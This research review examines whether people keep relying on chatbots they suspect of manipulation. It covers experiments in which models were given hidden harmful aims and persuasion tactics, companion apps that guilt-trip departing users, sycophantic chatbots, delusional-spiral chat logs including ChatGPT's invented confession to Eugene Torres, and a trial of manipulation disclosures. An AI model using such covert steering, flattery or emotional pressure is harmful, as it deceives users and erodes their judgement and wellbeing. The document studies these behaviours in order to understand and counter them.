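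The replication tested only one procedure, so it does not refute every form of dissonance theory, but it does remove a main support for the claim that people come to believe in what they have freely chosen to do. Even if that claim were true, it could explain how a victim loses her suspicion after paying, but not why she paid while she was still suspicious, or why so many choosers in the dice experiments took the worse die and went on distrusting the adviser.

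### Which of these pressures a machine can exert

Students were less willing to risk their money on Dunning's coin, which can't be offended, than on a person. If people think of a chatbot as something like a coin, they should feel no duty to trust it and no insinuation anxiety when they ignore its advice. The panhandler effect might survive, because a person may still profit when the advice is followed. A customer who doesn't care about a chatbot's feelings may still not want a small shopkeeper to lose a sale.

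People sometimes treat machines as they would treat other people. Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney (1999) had students work with a computer and then rate its performance. The students gave better ratings when that computer asked for them than when they answered on paper or on a different computer, as if to spare its feelings. Evelien Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with desktop computers and did not find this politeness. Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology socially while it is new to them. Chatbots are newer than desktop computers and hold conversations, so people may be polite to them, but this may also fade as people get used to them.

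Being polite about a computer's performance is also much easier than taking bad advice from it. A direct test could repeat the ferry experiment with a chatbot in place of the man. The chatbot would recommend the lottery to every passenger and tell some of them that its owner earns a bonus when people choose the lottery. If the disclosure still raised compliance, a second version could remove the owner and the bonus and have the chatbot say only that it is biased. This would show whether passengers were doing the owner a favour or avoiding insulting the chatbot.

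The existing experiments already show that anchoring and retracted claims can influence people without a human adviser. The anchoring numbers came from a wheel of fortune, and the people who learned about the warehouse fire read only written reports. A chatbot's numbers and explanations can still influence someone's decisions after they have stopped trusting it, even if they feel no social pressure from it.

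## Experiments with manipulative AI systems

Some people recognise that a chatbot's reply is manipulative and still prefer it to an honest one. *The Siren Song of LLMs* has the most direct evidence of this, from interviews with 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. In each of 11 scenarios, the researchers showed them a user's request and two possible replies, only one of which contained a dark pattern. In one scenario, a user asks which colour of light will help them fall asleep. Both replies recommend warm colours, but one adds a list of bedside lamps with prices. The researchers asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, without hinting that one of them was meant to be. They then asked which reply the participant preferred.

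The paper reports that participants recognised the manipulation in 310 of 374 comparisons (82.9%) and preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of those 310 (18.4%). Preferences varied a lot between scenarios. Among people who recognised the manipulation, 1 of 31 preferred the lamp advertisement, compared with 8 of 25 who preferred a reply that flattered the user about their IQ.

People preferred the manipulative reply most often, in 10 of 19 cases, when it gave the user the contents of a paywalled article. One participant said this might be "bad for the economy and society at large" but still preferred it. He was probably right that it served him, since any loss fell on the publisher. The scenario is therefore a poor example of people relying on a source that works against them. In the other scenarios, people preferred the manipulative reply in 47 of 291 cases, or 16%.

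### Did they notice by themselves?

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports that 17 of the 34 participants recognised the flattery, but gives the preferences of 25 who did. For the paywalled article, the corresponding figures are 15 and 19. The paper also reports that participants recognised about 7.5 of the 11 patterns on average, which would make about 255 recognitions rather than 310.

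The interview procedure may explain the gap. When someone saw nothing manipulative in either reply, the interviewer defined the dark pattern for them before asking which reply they preferred. The larger figures may therefore include people who recognised the manipulation only after hearing the definition. The paper doesn't say whether they do, but one participant's comments suggest so. She preferred the flattering reply because she wanted an exact number, and the researchers use her as an example of someone who accepted manipulation she had perceived. But they also quote her saying that she would not have realised it was manipulation "if it wasn't pointed out".

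If this explanation is right, the evidence about flattery is weak. Eight people would have needed the definition to notice the flattery, and eight preferred it, so there may be nobody who both noticed it unaided and preferred it. For the paywalled article, however, at least 6 of the 15 people who noticed the manipulation unaided must have preferred the manipulative reply.

The paper also doesn't report which reply people preferred in the 64 comparisons where they never recognised the manipulation. Recognition probably put many people off if they chose the manipulative reply in 60% of those comparisons, but it may have made no difference if they chose that reply in only 18%.

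### Why some people accepted it

Some people liked how the manipulative reply made them feel. One man said a flattering chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". The woman who wanted an exact IQ did not entirely believe the number, but the honest reply did not include one. She may have simply preferred an unreliable answer to none, whether or not she enjoyed the flattery.

Others found the manipulation convenient. One thought it made sense for a chatbot to suggest products from Amazon because so many people use the site. A few were resigned to it. One said of advertising in chatbot replies that "everyone expects this to be part of the business model".

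Resignation was also common among people who rejected the manipulative replies. Some planned to check facts elsewhere or tell the chatbot to stop advertising, but others thought users could do little except stop using it. The man who was relaxed about flattery had mixed feelings about another scenario, in which a chatbot suddenly asks a personal question. He said the question crossed a line and made him uncomfortable, but that users could not do much about it and that someone chatting for fun might enjoy it. The researchers quote him as an example of failing to recognise manipulation, feeling helpless and accepting it. His mixed reaction is a reason not to sort users neatly into those who resist and those who accept.

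Preferring a reply in an interview is also different from continuing to use a chatbot. The honest reply was on the same slide and took no extra effort to choose, so neither sunk cost nor a lack of alternatives could explain choosing the manipulative one. In the condition for continuing, *C* was zero and *A* was high, so the preference must have come mainly from *B*, the benefit that does not depend on honesty. Real users seldom see an honest version of each reply, so many people who rejected the manipulation in the interview might tolerate it at home. But the participants were judging replies to somebody else's request, and could accept a dubious one without any risk. The 18.4% could therefore be too low or too high an estimate for real use.

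### Chatbots with a hidden aim

Other researchers give a chatbot a secret goal and measure whether it changes what people believe or choose. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 233 people to make either financial or emotional decisions. Each person considered three hypothetical situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, each with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful trackers were one that probably did not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription.

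Participants rated the options, chatted with an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One tried to help the user, one had a hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option, and one had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

For financial decisions, participants moved to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the agent that had only a hidden goal, 59.6% with the one that also had tactics, and 28.3% with the helpful agent. (The paper's abstract gives different figures for the hidden-goal and helpful agents, 62.3% and 35.8%.) For emotional decisions, the rates were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%, in the same order. These rates include participants who switched from one harmful option to another.

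Some participants mentioned suspicions when describing their overall impressions, although Sabour and colleagues did not ask about suspicion directly. In the financial group, 13.2% of those who met the agent with only a hidden goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% for the agent with tactics and none for the helpful agent. In the emotional group, the figures were 8.1%, 9.7% and 2.5%. Other people may have been suspicious without mentioning it, or may have become suspicious only when they looked back on the conversation.

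The main results do not show whether people who mentioned a motive resisted better than the rest. In the financial group, the tactics more than doubled the share who mentioned a motive, but the rate of harmful choices barely changed. If suspicion had protected people completely, the 71.1% who mentioned no motive would have had to make harmful switches in about 84% of cases, compared with 71% under the same assumption for the agent without tactics. A rate that high is possible if the tactics worked much better on people who did not notice them, but it seems more likely that some suspicious people also switched.

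Slightly firmer evidence suggests that people who noticed an ulterior motive could still value the agent. In the financial group whose agent had tactics, 78.9% described it as helpful and 28.9% mentioned an ulterior motive, so at least 8% did both. That is only about three people, and they gave these opinions after making their choices.

### The PUPPET experiment

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday requests for advice on subjects such as money, health and relationships. Its experiment was based on PUPPET, a taxonomy that separates whether something is manipulation from whether it is wrong. The factors for identifying manipulation are how hidden the influence is, which weaknesses it exploits, and how closely it is tailored to the person. The factors for judging whether it is wrong are whose interests it serves, how vulnerable the user is,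 and whether the user could undo the result.

Under this separation, manipulation can have a good aim, and the researchers tested that too. A chatbot with a harmful commercial aim steered users towards spending and sponsored products, while one with a good aim secretly steered them towards cheaper alternatives. Both could use the same tactics, including guilt, flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority. Other chatbots had no hidden aim and gave balanced advice.

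The 1,035 participants rated their agreement with a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of five to ten turns, again with GPT-4o. Chatbots with a harmful aim moved beliefs in the intended direction by an average of 9.70 points without personal information about the user and 10.38 points with it. Those with a good aim moved beliefs slightly the wrong way, by 2.77 points without personal information and 0.36 with it. Together, the harmful and well-meaning chatbots shifted beliefs by an average of 5.83 points, compared with 1.44 for those with no hidden aim. The difference is small (0.20 standard deviations).

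The harmful chatbots may not have been more persuasive. Shen and colleagues point out that many people already agreed with the good aims, which left little room for their agreement to increase. Someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points but fall by 90.

After the conversation, participants rated how manipulative the chatbot had been and whether it had been pushing them towards a harmful decision. These ratings could show whether suspicious people changed their minds less, but that was not one of the four questions the researchers registered in advance. For their later trial of disclosures, Smith and colleagues adapted the harmful chatbot that had no personal information.

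Manipulation was hard to spot even for people looking for it. Two trained raters scored 17 of the conversations for manipulation on a five-point scale and gave the same score only 35% of the time. Of nine automated measures from earlier research, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how much people's beliefs changed, and that correlation was weak (0.137). A user who judges a chatbot by whether it sounds manipulative could therefore be wary in the wrong conversations.

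### Google DeepMind's study

The largest of these experiments also measured what people did. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, investments or food supplements. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics to pursue a hidden goal. In another, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A third group read cards arguing for one side instead of talking to an AI.

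Participants could then sign a petition or give up part of a bonus payment for a donation, an investment or a trial of a supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants did not learn this until the end. Their decisions are therefore better evidence of reliance than ratings on a scale, though the largest bonus was only a few dollars.

In the policy and investment studies, chatting with the model changed more beliefs than reading the cards did. It made people more willing to risk their bonus only in the investment studies. In the health studies, the model did better than the cards only at reversing people's preferences, and only when it had instructions to manipulate. Without those instructions, it was less effective than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had.

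In the policy conversations, the researchers found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the model's replies when it had instructions to use them and 8.8% when it had only the goal, but the two versions were about equally effective. Sabour and colleagues also found that adding tactics made little difference. In both studies, a one-sided choice of arguments may account for most of the effect. That would be harder for a user to notice than a guilt trip, because each argument can be reasonable and the user cannot see what the chatbot has left out.

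Akbulut and colleagues asked participants how objective, knowledgeable and helpful the model seemed, but their main results include no measure of suspicion. The closest indirect evidence of it is that beliefs and behaviour changed less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt. They changed more when it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. People may have noticed the emotional pressure and resisted it, but the model may also have started appealing to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting. The researchers did not correct these correlations for the number of comparisons they made, so some could be due to chance.

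An earlier experiment with ordinary web pages shows that people can resent pressure and still give in to it. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz (2021) tried to sign people up for a dubious data protection service. Mild dark patterns more than doubled the number who accepted, with little backlash. Aggressive ones made people angry but nearly quadrupled acceptance. The anger doesn't prove that any particular person recognized the design as manipulative, and some people may have signed up just to get past the screens.

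### Keeping people talking after they say goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and some of them pressure users who try to leave a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) collected 1,200 replies to farewell messages, 200 from each of six apps. The replies came from the real apps, but a language model played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion before saying goodbye.

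More than a third of the replies to a goodbye used an emotional tactic. Some implied that leaving would hurt the companion, and this guilt adds to *C*, the cost of leaving. Some hinted at something the user would miss, such as a secret or a photograph, which adds a new benefit to staying. Others carried on as though the user had not said goodbye.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large partly because people usually write very little after saying goodbye. If they send an average of 0.2 messages after a plain farewell, 14 times as many is still fewer than three. Curiosity and anger explained the increase better than enjoyment did.

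In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to see the app as manipulative and to say they would stop using it. Needy or coercive language had the worst effects. Tactics that extend a conversation by a few minutes could therefore cause an app to lose customers.

These experiments come closer than the others to measuring whether people keep using a system after they notice manipulation, because they include both perceived manipulation and continued chatting. But continuing to chat is weak evidence of reliance. A user who angrily writes "I said I'm leaving" has sent another message, but may have recognised the manipulation and be resisting it. Someone who asks what the secret is has also kept chatting, and may not have noticed the manipulation at all. A better measure would record whether people complied with the companion's requests, such as by sharing private information,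 and whether they came back the next day.

Participants' intentions to leave may also overstate how many users would actually leave, because someone who has talked to the same AI companion every night for a year has more to lose than a participant who has just met one.

### Why people return to a flatterer

Flattery can also make people want to come back. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who dealt with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In both experiments, they also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

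The sycophantic model mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and was less likely to consider their point of view. This may be why its users were less willing to make amends. It would also have made the bias hard to spot, because a user who hears little about a friend's side has less reason to think the advice is unfair.

On average, participants' trust in the chatbot rose along with their wish to return to it, so these results don't show that people go back to a source they suspect. Testing the effect of suspicion would require some participants to learn that the chatbot tends to take the user's side, and then choose between it and a more honest one. Those who still chose the flattering chatbot would probably want comfort more than an accurate judgement of the conflict.

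Flattery does not always increase trust. María Victoria Carro (2024) had people answer factual questions with the help of ordinary ChatGPT or a version designed to agree with them. After some compulsory questions, they could choose whether to keep using it. People with the sycophantic version trusted and relied on it less. They could also check its answers, and a wrong answer to a factual question is easier to identify than bad advice about a quarrel. This supports the idea that people more readily stop using a flattering system when they need accuracy and can tell they are not getting it.

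The effect of flattery also depends on how friendly the chatbot is. In an experiment with 224 people, Yuan Sun and Ting Wang (2025) found that a friendly chatbot seemed less authentic and was trusted less when it changed its opinions to match the user's. A less friendly chatbot seemed more authentic when it did the same. People may have seen the friendly chatbot's agreement as an attempt to please them and the cooler chatbot's agreement as its honest view.

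### Undetected influence and persistence

| Study | What people did | Evidence of suspicion | Evidence of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Siren Song of LLMs* | Compared two written replies | Interviewers asked about each pair | Preferred reply only |
| Sabour and colleagues | Chatted, then chose among hypothetical options | Unprompted comments afterwards | Change in preferred option |
| Shen and colleagues | Chatted about an everyday problem | Rating of manipulation afterwards | Belief shift |
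| Akbulut and colleagues | Chatted about a policy, investment or supplement | None in the main results | Belief change, petitions and use of a bonus |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Said goodbye to a companion chatbot | Rating of manipulation | Further messages and intention to leave |
| Cheng and colleagues | Considered or discussed a personal conflict | Trust ratings | Stated wish to return |

The experiments with hidden aims mostly measure influence that people may not have detected. An average shift in belief cannot show how those who suspected manipulation behaved. Suppose a chatbot moves 100 people by an average of 10 points, and 30 of them suspect it. Suspicion may have made no difference, with everyone moving by 10 points, or it may have protected the 30 completely, with the other 70 moving by about 14.

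Comparing the two groups would help but would not settle whether suspicion protects people. Someone who already disagrees with a chatbot is more likely to call it manipulative and less likely to change their mind. Suspicion would then seem to protect them even if it had no effect. Warning some people at random, as in the dice experiments, would avoid this problem. Asking about suspicion can also create it, so researchers could ask a random half of participants midway through the conversation and measure how much the question changes their behaviour.

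Researchers could learn more from the debriefing, when they tell participants about the chatbot's hidden aim. The experiment usually ends there, but many participants only then find out about the aim, so researchers can only study whether they keep relying on the chatbot despite knowing about it after that point. Shen and colleagues asked people during the debriefing whether the chatbot's aim was morally wrong. They could also have asked participants to rate their beliefs again and offered them another conversation with either the same chatbot or an honest one. This would show whether the chatbot still influenced participants' beliefs after it lost credibility, and whether any of them wanted to use it again.

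## Surveys, records and case reports of people who stay

Most of the chatbot experiments lasted a single session, so they can't show whether people who notice manipulation are still using the same system months later. Surveys and usage records cover people who have had plenty of chances to leave.

### Using a chatbot and distrusting its maker

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. It found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when the question was worded slightly differently. Of those surveyed, 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. That lack of confidence was also at 59% in 2024, so chatbot use grew by about half while people's opinion of the companies did not improve.

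These percentages describe all American adults, so they don't show how many chatbot users distrust AI or the companies behind it. The users and the distrusters could be largely different people. The 49% who use chatbots and the 40% who expect AI to harm society add up to less than 100%, so it is possible that nobody is in both groups. The 49% who use chatbots and the 59% who lack confidence in the companies add up to 108%, so at least 8% of adults, or about one chatbot user in six, must be in both. The real share of users who lack confidence is probably much higher, and could be all of them.

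Other answers give higher minimums. Among adults under 30, 66% use chatbots and 48% expect AI to harm society, so at least a fifth of young users must expect harm. In the whole sample, 71% thought that more use of AI would make their personal information less secure, and this group must include at least two in five users.

Among the chatbot users Pew surveyed, a quarter enjoyed using chatbots "not too much" or not at all, 22% thought chatbots hurt their creativity, and 15% thought they hurt their relationships. These people used something they disliked or thought was bad for them. They may have had good reasons, since 61% of users said chatbots made them more productive, and some people have to use AI at work.

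The polling company Ipsos reported in *People don't trust AI tools, but use them anyway* that two in three Americans who use AI say they use it without trusting it. Yet Ipsos also found that most people familiar with AI trust it to be accurate and unbiased, and someone who thought a chatbot was manipulating them would be unlikely to call it unbiased. Trust was weakest on privacy. For many users, "I don't trust it" may mean that they check its answers or don't tell it their bank details, which is a sensible way to use an imperfect tool.

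Neither poll included a question about manipulation. A man can have no confidence in AI companies because he expects them to put him out of work, and still believe that a chatbot's advice about his boiler is honest. A better survey would include questions about whether users think a chatbot's answers favour its owner, and then whether they followed the last advice it gave them. People would still be relying on memory, because they would be surveyed long after they had a doubt and decided what to do about it.

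Distrust does keep some people away. Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026) gives the reasons of the 51% of American adults who never use one. Of these non-users, 45% said a major reason was that they didn't trust chatbots to give accurate information, and 54% said a major reason was concern about their personal information. Counting minor reasons as well raises these figures to 76% and 79%. About four in ten American adults therefore avoid chatbots at least partly because they doubt the answers.

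Lack of interest was the most common major reason, at 60%. Someone who has no use for a chatbot loses nothing by distrusting it, and may mention distrust only because a pollster suggested it. Still, any poll of users, including the one by Ipsos, misses these people, much as interviews with scam victims miss people who backed out.

### Web users who know about dark patterns

In *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021) surveyed 406 British adults about manipulative design. The sample was chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. On a scale from −2 to 2, participants mostly agreed that the design of websites and apps could influence their own choices (1.05 on average). They were undecided about whether manipulative designs could harm them (0.00) and leaned towards not being worried (−0.29). They gave higher ratings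 on all three questions when asked about other people.

Participants then looked at ten screens based on real services. Nine of the screens contained dark patterns. Participants had between 10 and 40 seconds to find anything that might influence them, and 59% correctly identified the dark patterns on at least five screens. After reading an explanation of each design, participants rated how likely it was to influence them.

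On average, people who were more aware that design could influence them did not expect to resist it any better. The paper's title comes from a participant who felt this way about video streaming and booking accommodation. But people who were better at spotting dark patterns expected slightly less influence. Each additional pattern they spotted was associated with a drop of 0.58 points in their total rating of expected influence, which had a possible range of about 36 points.

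The first result is weaker than it looks because agreeing that "design can influence my choices" is close to agreeing that "these designs would influence me". The same people will tend to say yes to both, which could hide any protection that awareness gives them. The ratings are also predictions, and people who are good at spotting tricks may overestimate their ability to resist them. The survey shows that many people feel unable to resist manipulation they know about, but not that they are unable to.

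Participants' answers about particular designs are more informative.

| Design | Correctly identified by | Expected influence (−2 to 2) | Acceptability (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel page warning that few rooms are left | 84% | 0.39 | −0.39 |
| Clothing advert with an insulting "no thanks" button | 71% | −0.85 | −0.22 |
| Next episode that plays automatically | 49% | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Account page that hides the option to delete | 16% | 0.36 | −1.17 |

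Most people recognised both the hotel warning and the insulting button, but they expected only the warning to work on them. This may be because the warning might be true. A traveller who suspects the site of exaggerating can still lose the room by waiting, but loses nothing by clicking past an insult. People expected automatic play to have the most influence and also found it the most acceptable, perhaps because many viewers want the next episode anyway. Recognising a trick may protect people mainly when falling for it would get them nothing they want.

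### Resignation and the social media trap

Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues describe earlier research by Maier and Harr in which Swedish students thought that manipulation online was impossible to avoid and that benefits such as free services outweighed the harm. Only the first belief is resignation, since people can stay for the benefits without feeling trapped.

Nora Draper and Joseph Turow (2019) use the term "digital resignation" for wanting to control the information companies have about you but feeling unable to. They argue that companies encourage this feeling, for example with privacy policies too vague or tedious to be useful.

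In an earlier survey of 1,506 Americans, Turow, Michael Hennessy and Draper (2015) measured both parts of resignation in the same people, whereas Pew published only separate totals for use and distrust. Fifty-eight percent wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online but had come to accept that they had little. People who knew more about marketing practices were more likely to be resigned. Knowledge may have discouraged them, or they may have correctly concluded that they had little control. Either way, more information alone seems unlikely to help them. The survey was about data collection, however, and people can resent a company's tracking without thinking that its products manipulate them.

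Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, used real money to find out why people stay on social media. They asked US college students how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They also asked how much the students would pay, or want to be paid, for everyone to deactivate together. The students had a reason to answer honestly because their answers could affect what they received.

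Users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if others stayed. But they would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 for Instagram.

If a campus without TikTok is valued at $0, the average user's position is worth −$28 if they stay on TikTok and −$87 if they alone leave. Users therefore stay, even though they would prefer everyone to leave. The same economists call this a product market trap in *Product market traps in social media* (2026), meaning that many people feel pressured to use a product they wish did not exist.

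This is strong evidence that continued use doesn't prove approval. It is weaker evidence about suspicion, since students might wish TikTok didn't exist only because it wastes their time. The trap may be weaker for chatbots, because a person can stop talking to one without missing their friends' plans. It could become stronger if classmates or colleagues get ahead by using AI, since anyone who refused alone would be at a disadvantage.

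### How users rate conversations that may harm them

A few researchers have been able to study chatbot companies' records of what users do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from about a week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The researchers used other AI models to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values.

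Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In these cases, Claude usually validated what the user already believed, such as a theory that colleagues were spying on them, and less often invented something outright. In conversations about other people's character or what to do next, users often asked for a verdict or a script and accepted it, and few pushed back.

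In a separate analysis, Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. It was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or made judgements that weren't really theirs.

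People seem to have liked these conversations until they noticed that something had gone wrong. This is partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified the second group by their expressions of regret, and people who regret following a chatbot's advice are less likely to give it a thumbs up.

Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, often to a partner or relative. Many regretted it at once, and some said they should have listened to their intuition. If they had felt uneasy before sending the message, they relied on Claude despite their doubts, although those doubts may have been about the wording rather than Claude's motives. They may also have remembered more unease than they felt. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether any of these users came back for another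 draft.

The ratings matter because companies use people's preferences to train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores possible answers during training, and found that picking the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. If users approve of a harmful conversation while it is going on, a company that waits for complaints will hear about the harm late or never.

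### Chat logs from delusional spirals

In a delusional spiral, a user and a chatbot build up a false belief over a long series of messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Where the researchers could identify the model, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long.

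Moore and colleagues used an AI model to label the messages with 28 codes, such as whether a user expressed isolation or treated the chatbot as a person. None of the codes was for users suspecting the chatbot of deceiving them. Adding one would let researchers find the first message in which each person expressed a doubt and see what they did afterwards, though it would miss people who kept their doubts to themselves.

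At least one of the 19 did write down a doubt. This user told the chatbot that it was "just an AI" and might have lied, but suggested that it might not have known it was lying. The user decided to stay because "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". This user treated leaving as disloyalty, much as Jean Booth came to regret doubting Donnie. Loyalty made leaving harder (*C*), and the excuse made the lie seem less serious.

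Another user promised the chatbot that they would stop paying "the corporation that keeps you enslaved in here". The user was deeply suspicious of the company but sided with its product. A poll that measured only confidence in AI companies would have counted this user as distrustful, but that distrust did not protect them from the chatbot.

Some users raise their doubts with the chatbot itself. CBS News describes a user named Small who was waiting at a beach for a woman and anxiously asked ChatGPT whether she would really be there. "I am absolutely sure," it replied. In the week-long romance-baiting trial, one participant stopped doubting after he asked his partner whether the partner was using AI. Asking the source under suspicion can't settle the question.

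People may also have more to lose by the time they become suspicious than they did at the start. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had been through one. Many had begun with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, role play or intense collaboration.

Many people in delusional spirals probably never suspect the chatbot. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) found a loss of insight in 40.5% of 185 reports of harm from users, relatives and friends. A person who has lost insight into a delusion is not relying on the chatbot against their better judgement. People who knew something was wrong and couldn't stop are more likely to be found in the 13% of reports that describe compulsive use, but the published results don't include what those users believed.

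*DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots than those in the early reports, using conversation histories from 18 users who had reported spirals. The chatbots still showed behaviours typical of spirals.

All this research recruited people because they had come to harm. Moore and colleagues also left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. A user who caught a chatbot in a lie on the second day and deleted the app would not appear in any of it.

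### Eugene Torres

Kashmir Hill reported Eugene Torres's case in *The New York Times* in June 2025. Torres, an accountant in Manhattan, had been using ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May he asked it about the theory that we live in a simulation. According to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), he had no history of mental illness but came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. On ChatGPT's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

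Hill writes that Torres eventually suspected ChatGPT of lying and confronted it. It replied, "I lied. I manipulated. I wrapped control in poetry." It said it had done the same to 12 other people but was now going through a moral reformation, and Torres believed this too. ChatGPT then gave him a plan for exposing the deception, which included contacting OpenAI and the press. Torres was still talking to ChatGPT when Hill's article appeared. He thought it was sentient and that he had to stop OpenAI from removing its new morality.

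ChatGPT's confession wasn't true, although the case is often told as that of a man who learned the truth and carried on regardless. ChatGPT had no information about what had happened to 12 other users, and it probably generated a dramatic admission to fit Torres's accusation. The confession also seems to have soon restored his trust, as the romance fraudster's confession may have done for Vera. Torres was suspicious when he confronted ChatGPT, but by the time he followed its new plan he believed it had reformed. He therefore meets the test for a true case only briefly, if at all.

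The case shows that a person can discover a deception and then let the deceiver explain what it means. Torres needed somebody else to interpret the confession, but he had cut himself off from the people most likely to do it.

A general warning might not have been enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* uses a mathematical model to show that even a perfectly rational user can spiral into delusion when a chatbot tends to agree with them. Telling the simulated user that the chatbot may be sycophantic does not remove the danger. Real people have other weaknesses, but they also have options the simulated user lacks, such as asking a friend.

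We know about Torres partly because the plan ChatGPT gave him included contacting journalists. Reporters also had good reason to choose a story involving ketamine and a false universe over one about a man who grew tired of flattery and stopped using the chatbot.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, acknowledging that it had made the model excessively sycophantic. In August, the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Users protested, many under the slogan "keep 4o". In a public question-and-answer session, one user told OpenAI's staff that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. When it announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT the following month, users protested again.

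Huiqian Lai (2026) studied 1,482 social media posts from the first campaign and found two main reasons for it. Some users had built GPT-4o into their work and did not want to start again with a model that behaved differently. Others were attached to it as a companion. Many were also angry that OpenAI had given them no choice, and Lai thinks this helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. OpenAI similarly said that some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

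It's unclear how many of them suspected GPT-4o of anything. OpenAI had already withdrawn the worst version, and a user could know about the scandal and still see what critics called flattery as ordinary kindness. Only users who agreed that the model flattered them, and thought this worked against their interests, were relying on a system they suspected. The ChatGPT users who recognised its sycophancy but valued it as therapeutic support came closer, though not all of them thought it harmed them.

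After OpenAI restored GPT-4o, subscribers could choose it or a newer model from the same menu, so those who chose GPT-4o didn't do so because they lacked another chatbot or found switching difficult. By January 2026, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Most of the others had probably never cared which model they used, and many people never change a default setting.

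For the few who remained, GPT-4o itself must have offered something that the newer models did not. Making it easier to switch would not have helped someone who was attached to this particular companion, as Jean Booth was to Donnie.

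## Trials of telling people they are being manipulated

Some users fought to keep GPT-4o even after OpenAI admitted it was sycophantic. But a company announcement is a poor test of whether telling people about manipulation protects them, because many people never read it and it doesn't point to anything in their own conversations. Smith and colleagues tested a much more direct warning with their interface, DISARM, which names a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation.

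### The DISARM trial

Smith and colleagues paid 488 people in the United States to ask a chatbot for advice. Participants first rated how true they thought eight statements were, from 0 to 100, and how sure they were of each rating. They then chose one of the topics on which they had given the lowest ratings. The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a hidden, harmful aim linked to that topic. For example, if someone asked about managing money, it might nudge them towards risky decisions.

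For 250 people, this was an ordinary chat. The other 238 saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply. It warned that the chatbot could be manipulative, named the kind of pressure in the latest reply, and marked any earlier replies that had used a tactic. From then on, a small tag appeared under each manipulative reply. Clicking on the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting them, and the hidden aim it might serve. They could also open a running summary, laid out like a nutrition label.

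Without the disclosures, people's average belief in the statement rose by 15.3 points, from about 37 to just past the middle of the scale. With them, it rose by 3.3 points, or 78% less. The 12-point difference is half a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 16 points. Individual results varied a lot. If the shifts followed a bell curve, about 30% of the people who saw the disclosures still moved at least 15 points towards the chatbot's aim, compared with about half of those who didn't see them.

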